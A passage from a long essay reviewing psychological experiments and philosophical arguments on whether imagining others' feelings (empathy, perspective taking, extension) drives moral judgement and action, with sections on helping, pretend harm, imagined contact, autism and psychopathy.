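The participants who imagined or remembered helping also said they had thought more about the needy person's thoughts and feelings. Gaesser and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to find out whether this explained why those participants were more willing to help. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region that is active when people think about what others believe. Nineteen people attended two sessions about a week apart. The researchers stimulated this region for 17 minutes in one session and a spot about five centimetres behind it in the other. Immediately afterwards, participants read eight stories and had 12 seconds after each to imagine helping or to consider the story's style and source.

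Willingness to help averaged 5.59 after imagining and 4.38 after the control task (d = 0.77, about three-quarters of a standard deviation). Disrupting the region had no detectable effect on willingness or on how much imagining increased it. If imagining worked mainly by making people consider the other person's mind, the disruption should have weakened its effect. Gaesser and colleagues suggest that willingness depends more on how easily people can construct the scene. People construct scenes using the hippocampus and nearby regions, which the pulses cannot reach.

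However, the pulses did not disrupt perspective taking when people imagined helping, which is when the researchers needed to remove it. In the control task, people whose temporoparietal junction had been disrupted gave ratings 0.95 points lower for how much they had considered the person's thoughts and feelings. When they imagined helping, these ratings fell by only 0.19 points, which could be chance. Perspective taking may therefore still have made people more willing to help. With 19 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on willingness.

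The scanner results are hard to interpret too. When people imagined or remembered helping, they were more willing to help if their hippocampus was less active, which the researchers had not expected. They were also more willing when they found the task easy. Gaesser and colleagues infer that an easily constructed scene makes helping seem more plausible. But people already inclined to help may find it easier to picture themselves doing it.

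An experiment can avoid this problem by varying the scene itself. Gaesser, Keeler and Young (2018) found that people were more willing to help after imagining an event in a strong spatial setting than in a weak one. They also found signs that part of the benefit came from considering the mind of the person in need. The two explanations are compatible, since someone who pictures a flooded kitchen in detail will probably also picture the neighbour standing in it.

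Another laboratory has repeated the basic result. Ryan, Smitko and Campbell (2023), in *Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults' episodic simulation*, tested 83 younger and 91 older adults with problems such as finding an unflattering photo of oneself online or not having saved enough for retirement. Imagining helping made both groups more willing to help, and so did having been in a similar situation. When people imagined helping, similar experience seemed to increase their willingness through both vividness and perspective taking in younger adults, but only through perspective taking in older adults. This is further reason to doubt that the imagined scene alone explains the effect.

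Ryan and colleagues measured only what people said they would do, as did both 2019 experiments. The 2018 study also let people donate their own money to individuals in need. Those who had imagined helping gave more, but Gaesser and colleagues note that the effect was weaker on donations than on stated willingness.

### Pretending to hurt someone

People can also imagine themselves doing harm. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) asked volunteers to perform five violent acts that they knew were harmless. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he had a plastic pipe under his trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. Other volunteers watched someone else do these things. A third group performed nonviolent acts with similar movements,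 such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

Before each act, volunteers spent a minute thinking about what they were about to do or see. The researchers measured how strongly the volunteers' blood vessels resisted blood flow. This resistance increases when the vessels narrow under threat. The table shows its average change from rest.

| Group | While thinking about the act | Afterwards |
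|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless acts | 29 | −28 |

The difference appeared before anyone had performed or watched the first act. Participants about to perform it averaged 89.8, compared with about 30 in each of the other groups. Thinking about committing a violent act was enough to produce the reaction, even though they knew no harm would follow.

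One explanation is that the volunteers couldn't help imagining the assistant in pain. Cushman and colleagues reply that people who watched would have imagined the same pain, yet their bodies reacted much less. They conclude that people are also averse to the act itself, apart from its effect on anyone. But the comparison alone doesn't show this, because people may find suffering much worse to imagine when they are causing it. A driver who has nearly hit a cyclist is usually more shaken than a pedestrian who saw it, and surely part of what shakes the driver is the thought of the cyclist being hurt. The volunteers' own reports also complicate the conclusion, since those who performed the harm and those who watched said they felt about equally bad afterwards.

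An unpublished experiment by Dillon and Cushman deals with this objection better. Their volunteers caused the pretend harm themselves in every condition, but some pulled a gun's trigger with a finger, for instance, and others with a string. *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) reports that blood pressure rose more when people considered the typical method, although the imagined harm was the same. The typical movement therefore seems to matter in its own right.

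Miller and colleagues looked for the same distinction in moral judgement. They asked people how much it would upset them to do harmless but violent-looking things, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and how much it would upset them to see someone suffer, for example after stepping on broken glass. The same people then judged whether it was permissible to harm or kill one person to save several. In four experiments, dislike of the acts predicted condemnation of such harm better than distress at the suffering did.

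These dilemmas may have made empathy look less important than it is. People who hate to see suffering have a reason to spare the one person and a reason to save the others, while people who hate the thought of stabbing only have a reason not to do it. Miller and colleagues' fifth experiment varied, across different acts, both how unpleasant each was to perform and how much suffering people expected from it. Both factors made large, independent contributions to how wrong people thought the acts were.

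The aversion to violent acts may have come from responses to suffering. The psychologist James Blair suggested that children see others cry after being hit or pushed, and come to find the sight or thought of the act unpleasant by association. An adult can then recoil from hitting somebody without first imagining the pain. But this leaves people with little aversion to harmful acts that don't look violent, such as signing a torture order or pressing a button that releases a bomb, two examples from Cushman and colleagues. Lifting a wallet out of an open bag doesn't look violent either. The man on the train may feel no aversion to the movement, so it matters more that he pictures the woman waking up.

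### Parents who point out the effect

If children learn to dislike an act by connecting it with someone's distress, parents can point out the connection. Martin Hoffman called this kind of discipline "induction". A father might tell his daughter that her brother is crying because she knocked over his tower, rather than threaten her or act as if he no longer loves her. Hoffman thought that a child who shares a little of her brother's distress, and sees that she caused it, will feel guilty. After many such episodes, she may think of the effect before she acts.

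In 1967, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein studied whether the way American seventh-graders were disciplined was related to their moral development. Their measures included how guilty the characters felt in stories the children completed, and how considerate each child seemed to classmates. Among middle-class children, those whose mothers often used induction tended to score higher, and those whose mothers relied on force and threats tended to score lower. The study found few such links among working-class children.

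This fits Hoffman's theory but does not show that the explanations made the children more considerate. A girl who is easily upset by her brother's tears gives her father less reason to shout, so her character may influence his methods. Parents also pass on their genes, and those who explain things patiently may set a good example in other ways. Hoffman replied that parents have far more power over children than children have over them, so the influence probably runs mainly from parent to child. That is reasonable, but even a powerful parent can adjust to the child.

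Even if induction works, imagining may be only part of the reason. The father also tells his daughter why her brother is crying, which she may not have realised, and shows that he disapproves. She can also see her brother in front of her. To isolate the effect of imagining, researchers would have to give some children the same information and disapproval without asking them to think about how the other child feels.

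### Imagining a meeting

Psychologists have tested imagined encounters much more often with adults, mostly to reduce prejudice. In 2009, Richard Crisp and Rhiannon Turner proposed that people might become more tolerant of a group by imagining a pleasant meeting with one of its members. In a typical experiment, some young people spend a minute imagining a conversation with an elderly stranger, while others imagine an outdoor scene. Gaesser reports that the imagined conversation left young people less biased in favour of their own group, and that imagined contact has made people less anxious about real meetings.

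Miles and Crisp (2014), in *A meta-analytic test of the imagined contact hypothesis*, combined over 70 studies and found an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations across attitudes, emotions, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger on intentions than on attitudes. It was also larger in children, and in studies where researchers told participants to imagine the setting in more detail. This last result resembles Gaesser and colleagues' finding about vivid scenes of helping.

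Whether the imagined interaction was positive made no significant difference, which is surprising if the exercise works by making the other person seem likeable. It may instead make a meeting seem more familiar or more plausible, as imagining a cable subscription apparently did for subscribing. If so, the exercise would help people approach strangers without their learning anything about what the strangers think or feel.

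*Investigating Variation in Replicability* describes attempts to replicate 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. One finding came from an experiment by Husnu and Crisp in which British non-Muslims imagined either meeting a Muslim stranger or walking outdoors, then said how interested they were in meeting Muslims. In the replications, imagining contact significantly increased interest in only four of the 36 samples and significantly decreased it in one. The overall effect was only slightly above zero, and no sample showed an effect as large as the original.

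The count of four out of 36 makes the result look worse than it is, because a sample of about a hundred people will usually be too small to detect a small, real effect. The combined data did suggest a small effect, but the project gives little support for one as large as the original.

Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, combined 41 experiments on real contact between groups, using only outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance, and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. It would be odd if imagining a meeting for a minute had more than three times the effect of actually meeting people. Some of the difference could be due to what the studies measured, because it is easier to change how interested people say they are in meeting someone than how they treat others weeks later. Selective reporting is another likely reason. Miles and Crisp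 found a significant effect in unpublished studies too, but researchers can also choose which results to emphasise within a study.

### What people say and what they do

Most of this research relies on what people say they would do. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared such statements with choices that participants believed would really hurt someone.

Each of 20 participants met another volunteer, felt a mild sample shock and received £20. In each of 20 rounds, they could pay up to £1 to weaken or prevent a painful shock to the other volunteer, whose hand they watched on a screen. They could keep whatever money was left, multiplied at random by up to ten. The other volunteer was working with the researchers, and the videos showed shocks he or she had received earlier, but the participants thought they were watching live. The researchers excluded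 four people who seriously doubted this. Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

Those who read the description said they would keep £1.53 on average, while those who thought the shocks were real kept £12.52. Everyone who thought they were real kept some of the money. The researchers had also described the study to 88 other people, 74% of whom predicted that people would keep less when the shocks were real.

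The gap is striking, but the two groups answered different questions. People who read the description said whether they would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it, and the figures are consistent with two people saying they would keep everything and the other 24 saying they would keep nothing. People in the real task could give up part of the money in each round, so only they could compromise.

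FeldmanHall and colleagues' second study shows that the format isn't the whole explanation. They ran three more imaginary versions, each more detailed than the last, and the more detail people had, the more money they said they would keep. Two of these versions used the same 20 rounds as the real task. In the most detailed one, participants also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock, but the money and the later shocks were imaginary. These participants kept about as much as people in the real task. The researchers say this is because the added detail left people less to simulate.

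This seems to conflict with Gaesser and colleagues' finding that more vivid imagining makes people more willing to help. But their participants were told to imagine themselves helping, so the added detail made helping easier to picture. In the shock experiment, the detail also made it easier to picture keeping the money. Dewey's account allows for both results, because a rehearsal includes what attracts a person as well as what repels them. Someone sitting at home with plenty of money who imagines finding an open bag on a train may leave out how much they would want the wallet inside.

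People do not always behave more selfishly or harmfully than they say they would. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* summarises a study in which participants could press a button to divert a painful shock from several mice to a single mouse. People who only imagined the choice were twice as likely to do nothing as people who believed they were facing it. Those who preferred to judge acts by their outcomes were more likely to say they would press the button, but that preference did not predict what people did with a real button.

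## Whether moral action needs this imagining

The man on the train could have left the wallet alone just because he doesn't steal, without picturing the woman. In "Imagining Others" (2010), the philosopher Heidi Maibom argues that people can understand and keep their most serious obligations without imagining what anyone thinks or feels. She thinks such imagining matters mainly for kindness that goes beyond duty and for getting on with other people.

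Whether she is right depends on what people mean by saying that morality needs imagination. They may mean that without it nobody can judge an act wrong, nobody would act on that judgement, or no child could become a moral adult. They may also mean that someone who does the right thing without it has acted less well than they could have. An adult who judged and behaved well without imagining other people's feelings would be evidence that judgement and motivation don't need it. But that adult might still have needed it as a child, and something might still be missing from the way they act.

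### Judging that an act is wrong

Maibom starts with the reasons people give for not harming others. Some say that God forbids it, some that it goes against the natural order, and some that nobody could consistently want everyone to act that way. None of these reasons involves the victim's feelings. If judging an act wrong required imagining those feelings, people who give such reasons would fail to understand that murder is wrong, as well as being mistaken about why. Maibom finds that hard to accept.

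But people don't always know their own reasons. A man who says he spares his brother because God commands it may really be unable to bear the thought of his brother in pain. Maibom therefore turns to people who have trouble working out what others think. Young children seem to understand that some acts are wrong before they properly grasp that other people's thoughts can differ from their own. A child who expects Vicki to look for her violin in the red container, where it really is, may already know that hitting her is wrong.

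Maibom's other example is autistic people. She cites Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist and writer, who distinguishes really bad things from "sins of the system", such as smoking at her school. Grandin says she doesn't fully understand why sins of the system are wrong, but she never questions why really bad things are wrong.

Maibom assumes that moral agents must see others as creatures that can feel pain, anger and fear, but a child who knows that hitting hurts already meets this condition. She also accepts that people must ascribe thoughts and feelings to others to understand rules about thoughts and feelings. She believes that most rules against harm are not of this kind, but more of them may be than she suggests. She counts lying among the serious wrongs, and lying means trying to make someone believe something false. Whether taking something is theft usually depends on whether the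 owner agreed. Still, these rules only require people to work out what someone believes or wants, which they can do without imagining being that person.

### The evidence from autism

In 1985, the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith concluded that autistic children as a group do not use a theory of mind, meaning roughly that they don't work out what other people believe. Later researchers have separated cognitive from affective empathy. One proposal is that autistic people tend to have reduced cognitive empathy but heightened affective empathy. Another is that some of the difficulty comes from alexithymia, or trouble recognising one's own emotions.

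Other researchers doubt that only autistic people have the deficit. In a 2020 study, autistic children recognised kind acts by other autistic children, but non-autistic children did not. A 2014 Japanese study suggested that autistic people may empathise more with one another than with non-autistic people, though it had only 15 autistic participants. If each group misunderstands the other, tests of how well autistic people understand non-autistic people may underestimate how well they understand people in general.

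Researchers have also found that autistic people have a moral sense and care about others' suffering. This fits Maibom's view that they understand right and wrong, but it makes them poor examples of morality without empathy. Frith describes an autistic person who read about a hungry community and felt empathy because of having once been hungry too, which is close to what Smith thought everyone does.

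*The Indispensability of Empathy* (Vanderhoek, 2016) describes a stronger argument by Jeanette Kennett, that autistic people cannot empathise but learn principles that guide their moral judgements correctly. The newer research counts against the claim that they cannot empathise. Maibom needs only the weaker claim that they find it hard to ascribe thoughts and feelings to others, but people who find this hard may still be able to do it. She limits her argument to what she calls high-performing autistic people, and Grandin had learned a great deal about other minds by the time she wrote. Maibom replies that Grandin showed no sign of failing to understand morality as a child, when she understood little of what others thought. This is some evidence that moral judgement doesn't require skill at taking other people's perspectives. But it comes largely from one person's memories, and it can't show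 that someone with no empathy of any kind could judge an act wrong.

### Anger, guilt and the impartial spectator

Jesse Prinz, in *Against Empathy* (2011), argues that moral judgement requires emotions but not empathy. On his view, to judge an act wrong is to disapprove of it, and people disapprove by feeling emotions such as anger, disgust or guilt. They don't have to share anyone else's feelings. Someone may be angry that a neighbour cheats on his taxes, for example, without thinking of anyone it harms.

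The tax example shows that people can make some moral judgements without empathy, but they might make better ones with it. Prinz argues that empathy is an unreliable guide because it is prone to biases that can make it harmful. The participants who moved Sheri up the waiting list illustrate his worry. In extracts from a companion paper, which appear in *Not By Empathy Alone*, he accepts that a capacity for empathy might make us better people but warns against putting it at the centre of moral life.

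Smith's remedy for this sort of bias was for people to judge their own feelings and conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator, who knows the facts but has no stake in them, would respond. Prinz rejects this remedy. Churcher (2016), in *Can Empathy Be a Moral Resource?*, replies that Prinz has not looked closely enough at how Smith expected people to criticise and correct themselves, or at the social supports for sympathy that Smith described.

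Someone tempted to move Sheri up the list could ask whether a spectator with no favourite among the children would approve, and asking might well stop them. But they would be imagining the spectator's judgement rather than a child's pain, and the spectator would still need to know how ill the other children were. Kidder (2021), in *The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry*, draws on Smith but criticises his account of the spectator. Kidder recommends empathising with a wide variety of real people as a check on one's own moral views, but warns that people tend to empathise with those who already agree with them and then treat the agreement as confirmation. People could easily make the same mistake with a spectator they imagine.

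Even if people can judge an act wrong without empathy, they may need it to know what the act does to someone. Vanderhoek accepts that people can make some moral judgements without empathy, but argues that those capable of empathy ought to use it because it helps them understand the attitudes behind what others say and do. But people often misread others. Maibom cites studies by William Ickes in which people correctly inferred only about 22% of strangers' thoughts and feelings, and 36% of friends' and partners'. People who were more inclined to empathise did no better. Meeting the obligation Vanderhoek describes may therefore often require asking others what they think and feel.

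### Duty and kindness

Most of the evidence that imagining others moves people to act comes from experiments on helping. In a typical one by Batson, a young woman needs volunteers to run errands and help her look after her younger siblings, who might otherwise be put up for adoption. Maibom points out that helping her would be kind, but that people do nothing wrong by refusing. Such experiments therefore provide little evidence about what keeps people from killing, stealing or lying. Maibom adds that studies of whether empathic people are less aggressive have had mixed results.

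Batson's experiments on fairness come closer to duty. In the one with two tasks, 75% of those who imagined themselves in the other person's place and 75% of those without instructions took the better task, compared with 42% of those who imagined the other person's feelings. In the other, participants could keep all the raffle tickets or share them, and 83% of those who imagined themselves in the other's place shared, compared with 38% of those without instructions. Maibom doubts that sharing was strictly a duty. But many people would call keeping all the tickets unfair, not just unkind, so it is hard to say whether sharing counts as a duty under her distinction.

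Imagining may also work worst when people need it to restrain them. Maibom cites research by Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and others in which children felt much less empathy for people they had hurt than for people somebody else had hurt. Adults who want something also tend to judge what others think and feel in ways that suit them. If the man on the train wants the wallet badly enough, he may decide the woman looks rich and will hardly mind. A rule against stealing leaves him less room to rationalize, although he could still tell himself he was only borrowing the money.

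Maibom thinks imagining others is most useful in personal life. Grandin's co-author Sean Barron, who is also autistic, recalls flying into a rage whenever someone broke a rule he had made up. It never occurred to him that there were other ways to see things. He says that learning to take other people's perspectives helped his relationships a great deal.

This is good evidence that perspective taking helps people get on with one another, but it doesn't show that perspective taking has little to do with duty. Shouting at people and throwing things can hurt them badly. Many ordinary wrongs, such as humiliating a colleague or breaking a confidence, are less serious than murder but much worse than bad manners. Whether someone has committed one often depends on how things look to the other person. The man with the piano can't tell from a rule whether he would wrong his sister by arranging the sale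 before speaking to her. He has to find out what the piano means to her. Maibom herself says that morality, etiquette and ordinary concern are hard to tell apart in personal life.

### Growing up without empathy

Adults who can be moral without imagining others' feelings may still have needed empathy to become so. In *In defense of empathy*, Passos-Ferreira (2015) accepts that a creature could make moral judgements without empathy, but argues that human beings need it to develop into moral agents. She thinks a child who shows no empathy won't appreciate how her actions affect others, and so will have trouble judging those actions.

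Prinz thinks that children can learn morality through punishment and imitation. They copy their parents' disapproval and become distressed when others are, and the simple emotions they feel become attached to new situations. On his account, guilt is sadness that has become attached to having harmed someone you care about. Passos-Ferreira replies that imitation may teach a child to recognise sadness but can't teach guilt, because the child can't see what another person's guilt is about or what it moves that person to do. This is plausible, but parents can explain some of what children can't see, as when a father tells his daughter why her brother is crying.

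The dispute is also partly about what "empathy" means. Passos-Ferreira counts sharing another's emotion as empathy, whether or not it involves imagining, and the child Prinz describes, who catches another's distress, already does something close to this. If Passos-Ferreira is right, children may have to feel something when others suffer, but it wouldn't follow that they have to imagine being the person who suffers.

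The evidence does not settle even the broader claim. Prinz does not deny that more empathic children tend to be more helpful, but this is only a correlation, like Hoffman and Saltzstein's findings about discipline. Both sides also appeal to psychopathy, in which a lack of empathy often occurs with a lack of fear. *From ape empathy to human morality?* claims only that it "remains a live possibility" that empathy is necessary for the development of at least some forms of morality.

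### Right answers and right reasons

*Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) argues against Prinz that moral competence involves more than moral judgement. Sophie Grace Chappell makes a related point about action in *How to be somebody else*. She calls learning to inhabit other people's points of view "imaginative identification", and thinks an ethics that produced all the right outputs without it would lack something crucial. She argues that good people do the right things for the right reasons, and that in many familiar cases nobody can do this without imaginative identification. Her examples include commiserating with someone, accepting an excuse, getting a joke and soothing a stressed rabbit. She compares a person who lacks it to Searle's Chinese room, which gives correct answers in a language without understanding them. She also complains that Hare was more interested in people's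 wants than in the people themselves.

Commiseration is her best example. The clerk who reads "we are so sorry for your loss" off a card says the right words but doesn't commiserate with anyone. The rabbit example is less convincing. A vet may know that a dark, quiet box calms a frightened rabbit, and put the rabbit in one because it is frightened. She has done the right thing for the right reason, even if she has never wondered what it is like to be a rabbit.

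Chappell's examples also come from the part of life in which Maibom already thinks imagination matters. A man who leaves a wallet alone because it belongs to someone else has a good reason. If he never considered how anything felt to anybody, most people would think something was wrong with him, but the fault would show when he had to apologise or comfort a friend, not in his honesty about wallets. Chappell's claim that a genuinely good person must have some proficiency in imaginative identification is more plausible than the claim that every good act requires it. Experiments can't test Chappell's claim, because it is about what counts as being good. The evidence from autism doesn't refute it either, since people who find it hard to imagine others' points of view may still have some proficiency at it.

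### The king and the ox

People may also come to care about strangers without imagining themselves in their place. Schwitzgebel defends a method he calls extension, which he finds in Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. A person starts with the concern they already have for people close to them, notices that people further away are similar in the relevant ways, and extends that concern to them. If the man on the train would not want anyone to rob his sister while she slept, he can recognise that the woman across the aisle is no different in that respect and want the same for her.

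Mengzi appealed to the compassion of King Xuan of Qi, a despot who had invaded a neighbouring state and killed people who welcomed his army with food. The king had once seen an ox being led to slaughter so that its blood could anoint a bell in a ceremony. He could not bear its frightened look, like that of an innocent person going to execution, and ordered that a sheep be used instead. Mengzi told him that a king who could pity an ox could care for his people, and that denying this would be like claiming to see the tip of a hair but not a cartload of firewood.

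The story is an odd example to use in support of the method. The sheep presumably suffered too, but the king did not have to see it. His pity may have been mostly personal distress, which he relieved by swapping the animals. He could also have made his treatment of the two animals consistent by hardening himself against oxen. Schwitzgebel mentions the translator Bryan Van Norden's point that people who only want to be consistent can do so by caring less about those nearby. Extension therefore works only for people who want to keep the concern they have.

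It can also mislead people about what others want. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, someone whose four-year-old sister loves the board game Clue infers that other four-year-old girls would love it too. He admits that such inferences are risky. This one could go wrong in the same way as serving cherry pie to a guest who loathes it, although it starts from a sister's tastes rather than one's own. Schwitzgebel suggests that the sister will still be a better guide than oneself if the other girls are more like her.

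### Displaced self-concern

Schwitzgebel also objects to changing places on moral grounds. Someone who thinks "if that were me, I would want help, so I will help" bases their concern for others on displaced concern for themselves, whereas extension starts from concern for somebody else. He grants that seeing others as like oneself is admirable in a way, but finds it a bit egoistic to habitually decide how to treat people by consulting one's own hypothetical interests.

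The objection seems to confuse how people find something out with why they act on it. A mother who dips her elbow in the bathwater uses her own skin to find out whether the water would burn her baby, and nobody would call that self-centred. Likewise, the man on the train can imagine how he would feel in order to learn how the woman would feel, and leave the wallet for her sake. Smith imagined changing "persons and characters" with a bereaved father to argue that sympathy is not selfish. The objection is fairer against someone who is moved only by the thought of the loss happening to him, and who would stop caring if he were sure it never could.

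Maibom suggests that the Golden Rule may be about reciprocity, meaning that one should not claim treatment from others that one would refuse them. On this reading, the rule treats oneself as one person among many. Extension also favours some people over others. A stranger who learned that someone had helped her because she was like his daughter might wonder whether he would have helped her otherwise.

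Schwitzgebel has a better point about people who care too little for themselves. A woman who puts up with insults from her husband, and asks only what she would want in her sister's place, may conclude that her sister should put up with them too. Imagining how her sister feels when insulted would correct that mistake, but it might not help the woman herself. Extension could help her, because she already wants better for her sister and can apply that concern to herself.

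### Ninety arguments for giving

Schwitzgebel knows of no direct test of which method makes people care more, but he offers some suggestive evidence. He and his colleagues collected 90 arguments for giving to charity, mostly by philosophers and psychologists. Online participants read an argument or a control text and could then donate from a surprise $10 bonus. An argument by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer won an earlier round with 20 entries. They wrote that $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and that most people would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. They concluded that the suffering of children in poor countries must matter more than a thousandth as much as that of one's own child.

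| Type of argument | Number of arguments | Average donation | Average after all other arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | 8 | $3.29 | $3.43 |
| Extension | 6 | $3.86 | $3.38 |

The 14-cent difference for perspective taking could easily be chance. The 48-cent difference for extension is unlikely to be chance judging by the number of donations, about nine thousand. But it depends on only six arguments, which may have had something else in common, such as talking about children or about how cheaply one can save a life. The researchers had also planned to classify arguments only by whether they used perspective taking, and an independent coder identified the extension arguments afterwards.

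The study was a weak test of imagination. Under the contest rules, writers had to keep emotion to a minimum and leave out stories and particular people. The perspective-taking category also included "veil of ignorance" arguments, in which readers choose principles for a society without knowing who they will be in it. Readers can follow such an argument without picturing anyone going blind. The rules probably did less harm to arguments like Lindauer and Singer's, because parents who read about saving their own child's sight could picture that child.

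## People who can imagine suffering and do not care

An argument like Lindauer and Singer's can persuade only readers who already mind if a child goes blind. Someone might picture the child just as clearly and feel nothing, or even be pleased. Such people seem to have done all the imagining that parents and teachers recommend, but they still lack something they need to act morally.

### Scheler on cruelty

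Early in the twentieth century, the German philosopher Max Scheler argued in *The Nature of Sympathy* that cruelty depends on an awareness of pain. In his account, a cruel man enjoys his victim's suffering, and his pleasure grows as he senses the pain growing. A torturer also has to recognize what hurts to be effective.

Scheler distinguished between *nachfühlen* and *mitfühlen*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates as "to feel vicariously" and "to feel with". Someone who feels a sorrow vicariously grasps what it is like without having it. Scheler compared this to hearing a remembered melody in one's head in a silent room, which is more than remembering that a band once played it. Similarly, one can understand a drowning man's terror without being even slightly terrified. To feel with him is to respond to his terror as his. Scheler noted that it makes sense to tell someone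 that you can feel just what they are going through but have no pity for them. Novelists and historians need a gift for vicarious feeling, but they don't have to pity the people they write about.

Scheler also distinguished cruelty from brutality and from a kind of numbness. A brutal man is aware of what someone feels and disregards it. A person with severe melancholia may be so absorbed in their own feelings that they don't take in anyone else's. Drawing the melancholic person's attention to someone's pain might help, but the cruel man is already attending to it.

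Scheler described cruelty without reporting evidence about torturers, and his description probably doesn't fit every case. A boy who torments a classmate may mainly enjoy having power over him, and might enjoy it as much if the classmate were only pretending to cry. A torturer could also rely on general knowledge of what hurts, without feeling anything vicariously. But Scheler's argument requires only that some cruel people understand pain well, and it would be surprising if none did.

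People who can imagine suffering and do not care are a problem for anyone who thinks that fully grasping another's dismay involves some wish to prevent it. A torturer may follow his victim's pain more closely than a kind onlooker who has looked away, which makes it harder to argue that he has missed something. Such people are less of a problem for Hare's claim about matching preferences, since a torturer may dread being tortured himself and may even use that dread to decide what to do next.

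Scheler did not think that feeling with someone is always good. If Ann is delighted that Ben has lost his job, a friend who shares her delight is feeling with her, but Scheler thought that sharing a pleasure is moral only if the pleasure itself is.

### What Deigh thought might be missing

In *Empathy and universalizability*, Deigh (1995) asked whether people could know right from wrong and be able to control their conduct, yet not be moved by what they know. He used psychopathy as his test case and considered what, if anything, psychopaths fail to understand.

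Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to act on, and psychopaths might be inconsistent, making exceptions for themselves without realizing it. Deigh rejected this explanation after considerable argument. It is hard to defend because someone like the practised thief on the train can apply the same principle to everyone. He may cheerfully accept that anyone may try to take his wallet while he sleeps, and sleep with his hand on it. He hasn't contradicted himself, even though he would hate to lose the wallet.

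Psychopaths might instead be incapable of empathy. Deigh looked at research in developmental psychology and concluded that this possibility remained open. But someone can fail to empathise in more than one way. The thief might not realise that the woman will be stranded, or he might take up her point of view, realise it, and still see no reason to leave her wallet alone. Philosophers can argue about whether the second failure is a failure to understand what a reason is or a failure to care.

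Psychologists can test whether people with psychopathy are able to imagine suffering and how they respond when they do, though no experiment can establish that someone's suffering is a reason to spare them. Researchers usually identify psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare (not the philosopher R. M. Hare) developed. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) explains that an interviewer scores each of 20 traits from 0 to 2, and that in the United States a total of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. About 1% of the general population and 15–25% of adult prisoners reach that score.

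Lack of empathy is one of the 20 traits, so it would be unsurprising if people with high scores tended to lack it. But a person could score zero on that trait and still reach 30 on the others, so the total does not directly measure empathy.

### One's own foot and someone else's

*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports brain scans of 121 men in a North American prison. Of these, 37 scored at least 30 on the psychopathy checklist, 44 scored between 21 and 29, and 40 scored 20 or less. The men looked at photographs of hands and feet in everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and at similar photographs in which nobody was hurt. Before each set, the researchers told the men to imagine the scenes happening either to themselves or to someone else.

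When the high scorers imagined the accidents happening to themselves, they showed the typical response in brain regions involved in pain and in empathy for pain. In some of these, including the anterior insula, they responded more strongly than the low scorers. When they imagined the accidents happening to someone else, they responded less strongly there than the low scorers. Men with higher scores for affective and interpersonal traits, such as callousness and shallow emotion, also showed less activity in the amygdala, which is involved in responding to signs of distress, but more in the ventral striatum, which is active when people expect a reward.

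Decety and colleagues suggest that men with psychopathy may find other people's distress pleasurable or exciting. They are right to be tentative. The correlation between psychopathic traits and activity in the ventral striatum was 0.212, so the traits accounted for less than 5% of the variation in that activity. The study's summary describes this as a finding about the high scorers, but the significance level given for it fits a sample of all 121 men. Among the 37 high scorers, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

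Even a strong correlation would not show that the men felt pleasure. Activity in a brain region is good evidence of pleasure only if the region is seldom active without it. The ventral striatum also helps control motivation more generally, so the men may have been interested or alert without enjoying anything.

For a similar reason, the weaker response in the insula does not show that the men lacked concern. Decety and colleagues cite a review suggesting that the brain regions that respond to pain also respond to any striking event, whichever sense detects it. The men may have paid less attention to a crushed toe when they imagined it as somebody else's. The researchers did not report asking the men how much pleasure or concern they felt, and did not give them a chance to help anyone.

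The instruction also required less than the one in Batson's experiments. It specified whose foot the men should imagine, but did not include imagining how that person felt. A man could follow it by picturing a stranger's foot under a crate without thinking any further about the stranger.

The study is evidence against the idea that people with psychopathy respond weakly to every injury they imagine. Decety and colleagues think therapists might help some of them connect emotion with what happens to people by having them imagine their own pain. This might be a start, but a man who winces at the thought of his own crushed toe would still have to care when someone else's toe is crushed.

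### Watching and being told to empathise

Another experiment from 2013, by Meffert and colleagues, suggests that telling people with psychopathy to empathise matters a great deal. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* (Yoder, Harenski and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, in which people with psychopathy watched videos of hands hurting or caressing someone. When they were given no instruction to empathise, their anterior insula and another region involved in pain responded less than those of other people. When the researchers told them to empathise with the people in the videos, the difference shrank.

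Someone who responds when told to is presumably able to respond. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) makes the more general point that most earlier researchers had recorded how people with psychopathy reacted while passively watching or listening. The weak reactions showed that these people did not respond normally, but not that they couldn't. They may pay less attention to emotional things or be less motivated to respond to them.

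The same caution applies to *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* (2022), in which 19 male prisoners with strong psychopathic traits looked at emotional faces and listened to laughter and crying. Their brain regions for sensing and moving the body responded less than those of other men, but the prisoners only had to watch and listen.

Psychologists have also tested whether people notice another point of view when nobody asks them to. In one kind of test, participants count the dots they can see in a picture of a room, which also contains a figure who may see a different number. The researchers check whether the figure's view interferes with the counting. Chang and colleagues conclude from their review that people with psychopathy tend not to take other points of view automatically, but can do so when a task explicitly requires it. *Rational, emotional,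 or both?* (2021) cites a study by Drayton and others that supports the same distinction.

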